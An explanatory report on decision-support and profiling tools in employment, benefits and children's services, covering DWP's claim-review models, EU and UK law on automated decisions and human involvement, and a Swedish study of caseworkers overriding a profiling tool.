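# Decision-support tools in employment and youth services: escalation, professional authority and accountable decisions

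## What do these tools do, and where do they enter a case?

Decision-support tools are software whose scores, recommendations, flags or drafts inform a judgement that a person is responsible for making. Job centres, benefits offices, child protection agencies and youth services use them, as do the contractors that governments pay to help people into work. Practitioners are the people who make these judgements, such as job advisers and social workers. Caseworkers are practitioners in an employment service or benefits office.

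Agencies that adopt these tools tend to say that the software only advises and a person decides. That can be true, but having a person at the end of the process is not enough to make it true, because that person may have only four minutes for the case or may need a manager's signature to disagree with the software. Judging the claim requires knowing what the software does and at what point in a case it does it.

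### Five functions

Profiling means using personal data to estimate how likely someone is to have a given outcome, such as long-term unemployment. An employment service can use the estimate to decide how much help a new jobseeker gets, as Sweden's does. Some child protection agencies score incoming reports about children.

Matching tools pair a person with an opportunity, such as a vacancy, a course or a mentor. The software compares what a jobseeker has entered about skills and travel with what employers have entered about their posts, and produces a ranked list. Mistakes are hard to notice because neither the jobseeker nor the adviser sees vacancies left off the list.

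Selecting cases for review means picking the files in a large caseload that staff should look at again. The statistics may be the same as in profiling, but the output is a list of cases for staff to work through. Selection can be used to help people. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs job centres and pays most working-age benefits, has a model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* repeats the department's own estimate that the project keeps a further 715 cases a month out of arrears. Selection can also lead to an inquiry into whether someone has been claiming correctly, which is a very different experience for the person selected.

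Drafting tools turn a recorded visit or a few typed points into case notes, a letter or an assessment. They may not produce a score, but the next practitioner to open the file will read the draft as the account of what happened.

The fifth function is talking with clients. DWP has sought a supplier for a telephone system that lets callers speak naturally, identifies what they want and routes their calls. According to TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims*, the contract is worth up to £23.4 million, and its aims include self-service and "call deflection", which means reducing the number of calls that reach staff. A system like this can affect a case before any caseworker knows the case exists.

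### How widely services use them

A 2019 OECD count found profiling in about a third of member countries, but it is too old to show current use. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, surveyed English authorities about children's services in November and December 2025 and published the results in *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026). Of 151 eligible authorities, 110 replied. Seventy-nine per cent were using AI in children's services, and 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services.

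The survey asked about AI for any work, tasks or processes. Among the authorities that said yes, 95% named Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, and 53% named Magic Notes, which drafts notes for social work. The 79% therefore mostly reflects the use of assistants and drafting tools, and is not the share of authorities that score families. Statistical work looks much rarer, since a third of authorities had data staff who used methods such as regression. An earlier Local Government Association survey, begun in late 2024 and covering all council services, likewise found councils still exploring predictive analytics, such as for preventing falls and homelessness.

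The 4% figure understates how much governance is in place. A further 38% of authorities had an AI strategy for the whole council, 46% were writing one, and 74% already gave staff guidance on using AI. But guidance on using an AI office assistant may not tell a social worker whether she is allowed to depart from a score. Inspectors had also rated 32% of the authorities that did not reply "requires improvement", compared with 15% of those that did, so governance across all authorities may be somewhat weaker than the survey suggests.

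### One case, from registration to review

Daniel, an invented jobseeker, is 46 and has lost a warehouse job. His employment service uses a profiling tool to sort new jobseekers into standard support, which is mostly online, and intensive support, which includes a personal adviser and training.

| Step | What happens | Who can change what |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Daniel fills in a form on his age, work history, qualifications and health | Daniel can change his answers; the form's designers can change the questions |
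| Data entry | A clerk copies the form into the case system and leaves out two years Daniel spent caring for his mother | The clerk or a caseworker can correct the entry; Daniel can ask, if he knows of it |
| Score | The model estimates a 52% chance that he will still be out of work in a year | Analysts can retrain the model; nobody in the job centre can alter it |
| Cut-off | The service offers intensive support from 60% upwards | Senior managers can move the threshold |
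| Recommendation | The caseworker's screen shows "standard support" | The system's designers can add the score and the reasons for it, or hide them |
| Meeting | Daniel and the caseworker talk for twenty minutes | The caseworker can choose her questions; managers can lengthen the meeting |
| Decision | The caseworker places him in standard or intensive support | The caseworker can, if the rules let her depart from the screen |
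| Review | Daniel asks for a second look | Another official can replace the decision |

Data entry deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In the Local Government Association survey, half of the authorities let social workers record information directly into the system during a visit. In 32%, social workers wrote it down first and re-entered it later, and 17% relied on fully manual notes that were typed up afterwards. Half reported that poor data quality hindered information sharing between their own services. Children, young people and parents are the most likely to spot a mistake in the file, but only 4% of authorities had technology that let children and young people view their own records online, and 5% offered this to parents.

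A cut-off is the score at which the tool's recommendation changes, and it is a policy choice. If managers lowered the cut-off from 60% to 50%, Daniel would move into intensive support, although neither he nor the model had changed. They might lower it because the service had bought more training places. Daniel's place in the standard group therefore depends on the service's budget as well as the model's prediction, and a caseworker who tells him that the computer put him there leaves out the budget.

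At the meeting, the caseworker could still learn about the two years of caring. But if they spend the twenty minutes confirming what is on the form, they won't, and the cut-off will in effect have determined the outcome.

### The vocabulary of deciding

Discretion is the power, given by law or policy, to choose between outcomes after weighing the individual case. A caseworker has it when the rules let her excuse a missed appointment for a good reason and she must decide whether a night in hospital with a sick child counts as one.

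Professional authority requires more than that. It is the recognised power to make a decision and answer for it, together with the time, information and competence to use that power. Daniel's caseworker has professional authority over his placement if she may choose either level of support, can open his full history, has twenty minutes for the case and knows the local job market. A colleague with the same job title who sees only the label on the screen and has other clients waiting does not have that authority.

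An override is a practitioner's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. If the caseworker hears about Daniel's mother and puts him in intensive support, she has overridden the tool.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking. The caseworker sees "standard support", assumes someone has already looked into Daniel's work history, and never asks about the two missing years. Even a diligent caseworker can do this, because checking takes time and the label will look reasonable on most days.

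Escalation means passing something to a named person with more expertise or power. Services need two separate escalation routes, one for cases and one for concerns about the tool. If Daniel mentions suicidal thoughts, the caseworker passes his case that day to a colleague trained to respond. A service can write this down in advance as an escalation boundary, the stated condition under which staff must pass a case on. If the caseworker notices that four carers this month have scored oddly low, she reports it to the person responsible for the model, who can look at all the carers in the data. Staff who can only escalate cases will correct them one at a time while the fault keeps affecting new ones. Reporting the fault is not enough either, because an analyst may fix the model by the spring but leave Daniel in the wrong group.

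### When the software "only prioritises"

In November 2026 DWP confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model, software that learns patterns from past cases, to help choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review. Universal Credit is the UK's main working-age benefit, and the reviews are part of the Targeted Case Review programme. The department said that decisions on the selected cases will "always be made by a DWP member of staff" (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). It also said that some of the selection criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

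A month earlier, a minister told MPs, in an answer on the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) page, that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The two statements are compatible because DWP holds that claim reviews are not fraud investigations. The MP who asked the question also wanted to know how many referrals such models had made, what share staff upheld and how the rates differed between protected groups, but the minister gave no figures.

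A claimant under review has to produce evidence of her circumstances. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, from the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), records DWP's position that it will recover overpayments and, where appropriate, start prosecution or penalty action. In *Targeted Case Reviews*, the legal scholars Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023) expected reviews to cause distress and an administrative burden for claimants, many of them vulnerable. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) drew on interviews with 22 people who had gone through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), a claimant describes repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. One account cannot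 show how common such harm is, but the harm she describes comes from being reviewed at all, and a correct decision at the end would not undo it.

The phrase "only prioritises" is a problem because the assurance that staff decide applies only to the outcome of a review, and the model selects claims before that. A reviewer who finds the claim in order can close the case but cannot override the selection. She also cannot help people the model does not select. Some reviews find that DWP has been paying too little, so a claimant who is not selected may miss money she is owed.

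An older DWP model shows how the burden can fall unevenly. Since 2021 the department has used it to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums for people waiting for their first payment. The model refers the riskiest requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP's own fairness analysis found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while staff rejected the referred requests at an equivalent rate in both groups.

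Equal rejection rates don't fully show that a model treats two groups equally. Suppose a thousand people from each group apply, the model refers 100 from the first and 50 from the second, and staff reject half of the referrals in each. The rates match, yet 50 people in the first group and 25 in the second went through a check that ended in approval, at a time when they were short of money. Automation bias could also push up rejections in both groups if employees know that a referral means high risk. The rejection rate, which seems to support the model's referrals, would then be partly caused by the model. The analysis was clearer for claimants aged 35 and over, whom the model referred more often although their referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP promised to retrain the model.

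The gains from that model look small. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests that it had flagged, which saved less than £5 million over three years.

Critics of the new trial also cite a figure from the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, that only 21% of Targeted Case Reviews find a payment error. This matches DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which shows that staff had completed 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025 and found errors, including underpayments, in 243,600 of them. The share with errors fell as the programme grew, from 32% in the first year to 24% and then 20%, which the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) notes was below what DWP had expected.

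The 21% is a fair measure of how many people go through a review for nothing, but it is weak evidence about the model. It describes a period that ended more than a year and a half before the trial came to light, and DWP's release does not split the results by how staff or software chose the cases. The low rate may even be a reason to use the model, because better selection could spare many people a review. In 2024–25 DWP carried out 923,630 reviews and found 187,800 incorrect claims. If better selection doubled the success rate to 40%, the department could find as many with about 470,000 reviews and leave some 450,000 correct claims alone. That assumes DWP would then review fewer people, which it may not do, since the programme set out to employ 5,930 full-time reviewers.

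DWP's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, has said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. To check the model's performance, the department would need to run it alongside the existing method and a random sample over the same months, and count for each group of claimants how many reviews found an error and how many did not.

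## What does the law require of the person who decides?

DWP's promise that a member of staff will always make the decision matters legally because people have stronger rights against a decision that software makes alone. Courts and regulators will want to know what the caseworker could have changed and whether she checked it. The same answer may meet the requirements of one law but not another.

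Daniel's case can serve as the test if we make the conditions worse. Suppose his employment service cuts the meeting from twenty minutes to ten. The caseworker's screen shows "standard support" without the score or the reasons for it. She is free to move a jobseeker to intensive support, but she follows the screen in 98 cases out of 100.

### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies when a decision about a person is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects. The article gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, but in practice it works as a ban because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held that nobody needs to invoke it.

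A service can make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A public employment service will usually need an authorising law, because a jobseeker who depends on the service cannot easily refuse consent. That law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give a point of view and challenge the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which matters for Daniel because the registration form asked about his health. Youth services have a further reason for care because, under Recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, solely automated measures of this kind should not concern a child. A recital guides interpretation but is not binding by itself.

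Article 22 may apply to Daniel's placement even though a caseworker confirms it, given the CJEU's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German company that calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

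The German court handling the case had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" where the score is too low. On that basis, the CJEU held that the score was itself a decision under Article 22 because it played "a determining role" in what the bank did. The court's reasoning matters for other services. The judges first interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. They then treated the "solely automated" condition as met because SCHUFA's software produced the score, without examining how carefully anyone at the bank had looked at it. They did not consider the bank's habit of following the score until afterwards, when they used it as proof that the score had a significant effect.

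The judges also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

A category that caseworkers follow 98% of the time seems to play a determining role. But lawyers can disagree about Daniel's case, because the same service calculates the score and makes the decision. No third party is involved, and the service already holds the information he would want. Its lawyer would argue that the ruling concerns a score that one organisation sends to another, and that here the caseworker makes the only decision. Daniel's lawyer would reply that the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on how many organisations are involved. The order of the judgment helps Daniel, since the Court reached its conclusion from the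 three conditions and cited the gap as support. But the Court also tied that conclusion to circumstances like those in the case before it. A jobseeker would have an easier argument if a ministry produced the score and a contracted provider made the decision.

It is also unclear how often caseworkers can follow a tool before its score, rather than their judgment, determines the outcome, and the CJEU set no percentage. Caseworkers might agree with a tool because they have checked it and it is usually right, or because they have stopped checking, and the agreement rate is the same either way. A service has a decent argument that its caseworkers determine the outcome if it can show that they actually check the score, but not if it relies only on their presence. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public page, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes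 processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention". Anyone who read that line alone could conclude that a single click is enough human intervention, which would be risky to assume after SCHUFA.

### What Daniel can ask to have explained

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

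The Court held that she was owed an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not remove this duty. She must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision, and the Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

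A service can try this on its own letters. Suppose Daniel's letter said that he scored 52%, that intensive support starts at 60%, and that two years spent caring for a relative would have raised his score to 61%. He would see that the clerk had left those years out. His caseworker could not write that letter because her screen shows only the category, but someone in the service has to be able to.

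The service also cannot refuse access simply because its supplier regards the model as a trade secret. The CJEU held that the disputed information must go to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access when a trade secret was at stake.

This right to an explanation depends on Article 22. If the caseworker really makes the decision, Daniel can still see his personal data and have mistakes corrected, but he may lose the right to an explanation of how the score works. More human involvement can therefore leave a person with less information about the software, even though it may still have influenced the decision.

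### The United Kingdom's test of human involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

The UK rules on automated decisions have moved from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the regulator's summary quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). A UK service may now let software make many significant decisions alone, but it has to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

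However, the exception for sensitive data is wide. If a solely automated decision rests even partly on health data, the service needs either explicit consent to all the processing behind the decision, or both a substantial public interest ground and a contract or law that supports the decision. These restrictions would apply if a model used Daniel's answer about his health, even if the answer contributed very little to his score.

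A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which cases have meaningful human involvement.

Most of the practical detail comes from the regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office became the Information Commission in September 2026 and still uses the initials ICO. Its draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what the person involved should be able to do:

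- review the decision early enough to affect it
- influence the outcome
- use discretion and authority to change the decision
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors

The draft applies these criteria to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement either. The service should also record how the decision-maker took part.

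Daniel's placement is probably significant enough for the rules to apply, since the ICO lists employment opportunities and access to essential public services among the effects to consider. His caseworker has the authority to change the category, and she meets him before it takes effect. She does badly on the other points because she cannot understand an output without seeing the score or the reasons, and she is unlikely to take account of the two years missing from the file. The draft sets no minimum meeting length, so a ten-minute meeting is not in itself a breach, but the service would have to explain how she does all this in that time.

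A caseworker who agrees with the tool's output in 98 of 100 cases can still pass the UK test. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes a 2019 article in which the ICO warned about reviewers who routinely agree with the output and also cannot show that they have genuinely assessed it. The caseworker is in a much stronger position if she can show what she weighed in those 98 cases.

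The ICO's work on recruitment fits the job centre better than its general guidance. Most of the employers it spoke to believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that many decisions were solely automated. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software labels candidates red, amber or green. A manager reads the green applications properly but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager's training required a review of every score. The same could happen in Daniel's service. If caseworkers carefully review people labelled "intensive" because training places are expensive, but accept every "standard" label without checking it, only the people labelled "intensive" get a human decision.

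*Humans in the lead* (2026), produced by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two roles for human review. Review helps to determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the service also owes it to people under data protection law. A review after Daniel complains can meet that duty, provided the reviewer has "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", in the words of a European guideline that the ICO quotes. But it comes too late to make the original placement a human decision.

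Services should treat the draft criteria as the regulator's view rather than settled law. The consultation closed in May 2026, but the ICO's advertising report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The earlier guidance stands until the ICO finishes the new version. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which was still to come on 9 November, according to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

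A service's lawyer could argue that the Act covers only decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and that a caseworker who meets the jobseeker and can change the result provides some. The ICO's criteria are stricter, but the courts may or may not adopt them. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it. Daniel's lawyer could still argue that the category is itself the decision, because the ICO's draft defines a decision broadly enough to include an outcome that may influence what someone does next.

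A service must assess the data protection risks beforehand if it evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases significant decisions on the result. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* states that this duty applies even when the processing is not solely automated.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, attaches its duties to the system, so they can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. These include systems that public authorities, or contractors acting for them, use to judge eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also covers software that determines who gets into vocational training, and recruitment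 software, including software that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The recruitment category could cover some of the matching tools in job centres.

Daniel's tool probably belongs on the list, because it affects whether he gets intensive support, which comes with an adviser and training that he cannot get otherwise. The Act's preamble also mentions loss of employment when it explains what essential services are. The service might still argue that every jobseeker gets some support, so the tool determines only how much help he receives, not whether he is eligible. Child protection screening is harder to classify, because Annex III has no entry for child protection as such, and a score that helps a social worker decide whether to investigate a family does not grant or withhold a benefit.

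Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment that a person will make. A listed system that profiles people never qualifies, even if it only advises. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's economic situation, health or performance at work. Estimating whether Daniel will still be unemployed in a year is clearly profiling, but converting his CV into a standard format probably isn't.

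A service might instead argue that its tool is not AI. The Act is not meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people, so a points table that officials drew up by hand should fall outside it. It is less clear whether the Act covers a simple statistical model that takes its weights from past cases.

If the tool is high-risk, Article 14 places the first duty on the provider, which must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Daniel's caseworker can disregard the category but has no way to interpret it. Training will not help her much if the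 provider designed a screen that hides the information she would need to do so.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, here the employment service. The service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act sets no minimum time for a case, but support would be hard to call adequate if caseworkers had no time to open a jobseeker's history before the next appointment. The service must also tell people, including Daniel, when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

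Under Article 27, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the systems in Annex III. This duty is therefore likely to apply to a contracted employment provider. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how human oversight will work, and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs. An honest assessment by Daniel's service would have to record that its safeguard was a ten-minute meeting with a caseworker who could not see the score.

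Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so Daniel could ask for an explanation even if his caseworker had thought hard about his case. This closes part of the gap that Article 15 of the GDPR leaves. Lawyers may disagree about how much, because explaining the role of a score could require less than explaining how the software calculated it.

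The EU has postponed these high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The GDPR applies in the meantime. A service that signs a three-year contract for a tool now will still be using it when the new duties begin.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Under the original version, a department had to complete an impact assessment before launching a system. The assessment placed the system at one of four levels, depending on how seriously its decisions could affect people and how hard the effects would be to reverse. Systems at the two lower levels could make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human had to make the final decision at the two higher levels.

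Daniel's right to a human decision would then depend on how officials rated the loss of a year's training. If they thought the effect moderate and reversible, software could place him by itself. If they thought it serious and hard to undo, a caseworker would have to decide. This approach lets a department know before launch where it needs staff, and avoid pretending that someone has considered thousands of minor decisions. But a requirement that a human make the final decision is easy to meet on paper. Daniel's caseworker would appear to meet it, whereas applying the UK regulator's criteria would reveal most of what is wrong with her position.

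### When an official must keep an open mind

Judges in England and other common-law countries developed rules on how officials may use discretion long before data protection law existed. An official may not let someone else exercise her discretion. She also may not fetter it, which means following a policy so rigidly that she no longer considers the individual case.

An English case from 1970, *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, is a good example of surrender. A company wanted to extract gravel from farmland, and the housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the law had given the decision to the housing minister and he had in effect let a colleague make it. He could have considered the objection and agreed with it, but he could not treat it as conclusive. A caseworker who treated a category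 on a screen as conclusive would be surrendering the decision in the same way.

The leading case on fettering, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, also dates from 1970. The ministry refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, so it got nothing for them. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the ministry could have such a rule as long as it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost because the ministry had listened to its case.

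The 60% cut-off is a rule of the same kind. A service with a limited number of training places may adopt such a rule and expect caseworkers to follow it in most cases, so an agreement rate of 98% does not prove that they have fettered their discretion. The common law is more lenient here than SCHUFA, where the score's influence across many cases counted against the company. A judge would care more about what would have happened if Daniel had mentioned his mother. If the caseworker had time to hear him and was willing to move him, the placement could well be lawful even though she agreed with the screen. If her managers had told her never to depart from the category, the placement would be very hard to defend.

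All of this assumes that the law gives the official a choice. Where a statute fixes the outcome, she has no discretion to surrender, and Daniel would have to rely on his data protection rights or challenge the statute. Services also need to notice when the law changes. In Australia, software kept cancelling jobseekers' payments after Parliament had given officials a choice, and the cancellations were unlawful.

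Lawyers can also disagree about how much of the advice she follows an official has to understand. Ministers often rely on experts without redoing their calculations, and a service could argue that a caseworker may rely on a model in the same way. But a minister can read the expert's reasons and ask questions about them, while Daniel's caseworker sees only two words on a screen. Showing her the score and the entries behind it would partly answer that objection, and would probably cost less than longer meetings.

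## How do employment services divide the decision between tool and caseworker?

In 2022 hundreds of Swedish caseworkers used a screen much like the one Daniel's caseworker has. It showed a category but not the score behind it. They could change the outcome, although some changes were much easier than others. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, describes the rules they worked under and estimates what happened to jobseekers when caseworkers departed from the tool.

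### From 26 inputs to one of three categories

A Swedish jobseeker registers online on the first day of unemployment and books a remote meeting, usually within two weeks. The employment service then enters 26 pieces of information into its model. Many of these come from the registration form, including age, gender, country of birth, disability, education and the job the person wants. The service adds its own records of earlier unemployment and programmes, and facts about the person's postcode, such as median income and the share of residents out of work.

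The 2022 model estimated the chance that the person would find full-time work within six months and the chance of part-time work, and added the two together. The sum ran from 0 to 1, and a higher score meant better prospects. The service turned the score into one of three recommendations:

- independent search, mostly with online tools
- job search assistance from a private contractor, which includes coaching, help with a CV and interview practice
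- intensive support, such as vocational training or a language course

The cut-offs depended on how long the person had been out of work. For the first 250 days, which the service shortened to 180 in September 2022, anyone who scored above 0.2 got "independent search" and anyone below it got "intensive support". After that, job search assistance became available and the required score rose with time, so a jobseeker's category could change simply because months had passed.

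At the meeting the caseworker went through standard questions, such as whether the person had health problems that might affect finding a job. She could also correct the inputs and rerun the model, which changed the recommendation in 5% of first meetings. The service then expected her to make an overall judgement based on the person's job prospects and what a programme might do for them.

### Some departures needed a committee

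A caseworker could move someone between independent search and intensive support on her own authority, but she needed a committee's approval to move anyone into job search assistance. If the tool had recommended job search assistance, she could choose something else, but the service strongly advised against overriding the recommendation and required her to record a reason.

Suppose Daniel has been out of work for nine months and the tool shows "independent search", but his caseworker thinks he needs help with his CV and interview practice. She would have to ask a committee for that help, although she could send him on a vocational course without asking anyone. This rule makes more sense as a way to control spending than as a way to give the most serious decisions the most scrutiny. The service buys this kind of job search assistance from private companies and built the tool partly to influence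 how many people it sends them.

Rambjer's count of 131,363 decisions, a slightly different sample from the one behind her main results, compares the tool's recommendations with the placements.

| Tool's recommendation | Placed in independent search | Placed in job search assistance | Placed in intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
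| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

Nobody entered job search assistance against the tool's recommendation. The committee is probably not the only reason, since almost 95% of decisions came in the first 180 days, when jobseekers generally did not qualify for that service. More surprisingly, the middle row shows that caseworkers followed a recommendation of job search assistance only 32% of the time, despite the advice and the duty to give a written reason for departing from it.

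If we count only the choice between independent search and some kind of support, caseworkers departed from the tool's recommendation in 13.5% of cases. They did so in 9% of cases where it recommended independent search and 54% where it recommended support. Near the cut-off, the recommendation switched abruptly from one category to the other, but placements changed gradually. The recommended category seems to have made little difference for borderline jobseekers, which is the opposite of what we would expect from staff with automation bias.

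The 54% may be too high, though. The service's data had no field for the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer inferred it, mostly from whether the person started a programme within three months. Someone whose caseworker approved a course but who waited more than three months for a place would be counted as left to search alone, so some of the 4,034 apparent overrides in the bottom row could be people on waiting lists.

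### What happened when caseworkers departed from the tool

Caseworkers are usually hard to compare because some get more difficult clients than others. In Sweden's central offices, jobseekers pick a time slot without knowing whom they will meet, and the service spreads the slots among caseworkers in no systematic way. Rambjer could therefore treat the assignment of jobseekers to caseworkers as nearly random. Her main sample covers 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022, and she used payroll tax records to see who found full-time work.

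When a caseworker sends someone on a course, nobody can observe how that person would have done alone, so the result of following the tool can't be checked directly. Rambjer instead estimated it from differences between caseworkers, who left anywhere from 71% to 97% of their clients to search alone. For people above a given score, she plotted the employment rate against the share each caseworker left alone, then extended the line to 100%. This gave an estimate of how many would have found work if caseworkers had sent none of them to a programme. She repeated this for many scores to estimate the tool's results for any share of people left to search alone.

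She then compared caseworkers with the tool at the same share left to search alone. A decision-maker who is good at recognising need will leave the people with the best prospects to search alone, so more of them should be in work six months later. Under the caseworkers' choices, the employment rate in this group was 1.3 percentage points lower than under the tool's. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool, although 71% did better than random placement. (One sentence in the paper puts the average caseworker below random placement, but its table of results shows her half a point above.)

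The 1.3 points measure how well support was aimed at need, not jobs lost across the country. Out of 1,000 people whom caseworkers left to search alone, about 13 fewer found work than if the tool had picked the 1,000, because caseworkers had left out some people who needed help and helped others who would have managed without it.

Managers' choices had an effect of similar size. Ranking people by the raw score would have beaten random placement by 2.8 points, but the service's cut-offs for time unemployed reduced that advantage to 1.8. The cut-offs gave priority to people who had already been unemployed for a long time over people who were at high risk but had only just lost their jobs. There may be good reasons for that policy, but it lowered accuracy by 1 point, and anyone who wants to restrict caseworkers because they lowered it by 1.3 should look at the cut-offs too.

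Rambjer also looked at employment across all jobseekers, whether or not they got support. People who happened to meet a caseworker who often overrode the tool were slightly less likely to be in full-time work six months later. Going from no overrides to the average rate lowered employment by 1.4 points. At twelve months the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. People tend to search less while they attend a programme, which could cause such a temporary dip, but Rambjer attributes most of the fall to which people got support rather than how many.

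### Why predicting need is different from predicting benefit

The Swedish tool predicts who will struggle to find work, but not who will gain from a programme, and these can be different people. Daniel's service estimates that he has a 48% chance of being in work within a year. Suppose training would raise his chance to 63%, and would raise that of another jobseeker, Anna, from 10% to 12%. Anna needs help more, but Daniel would gain more from the only place left on the course.

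Sweden's government wants its employment service both to prioritise people at risk of long-term unemployment and to get more people into work. Rambjer expresses the value of giving someone a place as

α(1 − y) + (1 − α)γ

where y is the person's chance of finding work without support, γ is how much the support would add to it, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that policymakers put on need. If need and benefit count equally (α = 0.5), Anna's value is 0.46 and Daniel's is about 0.34, so she gets the place. If need counts for only a fifth (α = 0.2), Daniel wins by 0.22 to 0.20. The model cannot supply the weight, because it is a political choice.

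Ranking people by need produces the most employment only if people with worse prospects always benefit more from a programme, without exceptions like Daniel and Anna. Rambjer considers this unlikely. A tool could therefore predict unemployment perfectly and still direct support to people who gain little from it, so a caseworker could be right to override a score she knows is accurate.

If the Swedish caseworkers had succeeded in moving support to the people who would benefit most, overall employment should have risen, but it fell slightly. Rambjer's preferred explanation is that they tried to do this but misjudged who would benefit, or expected too much from the programmes.

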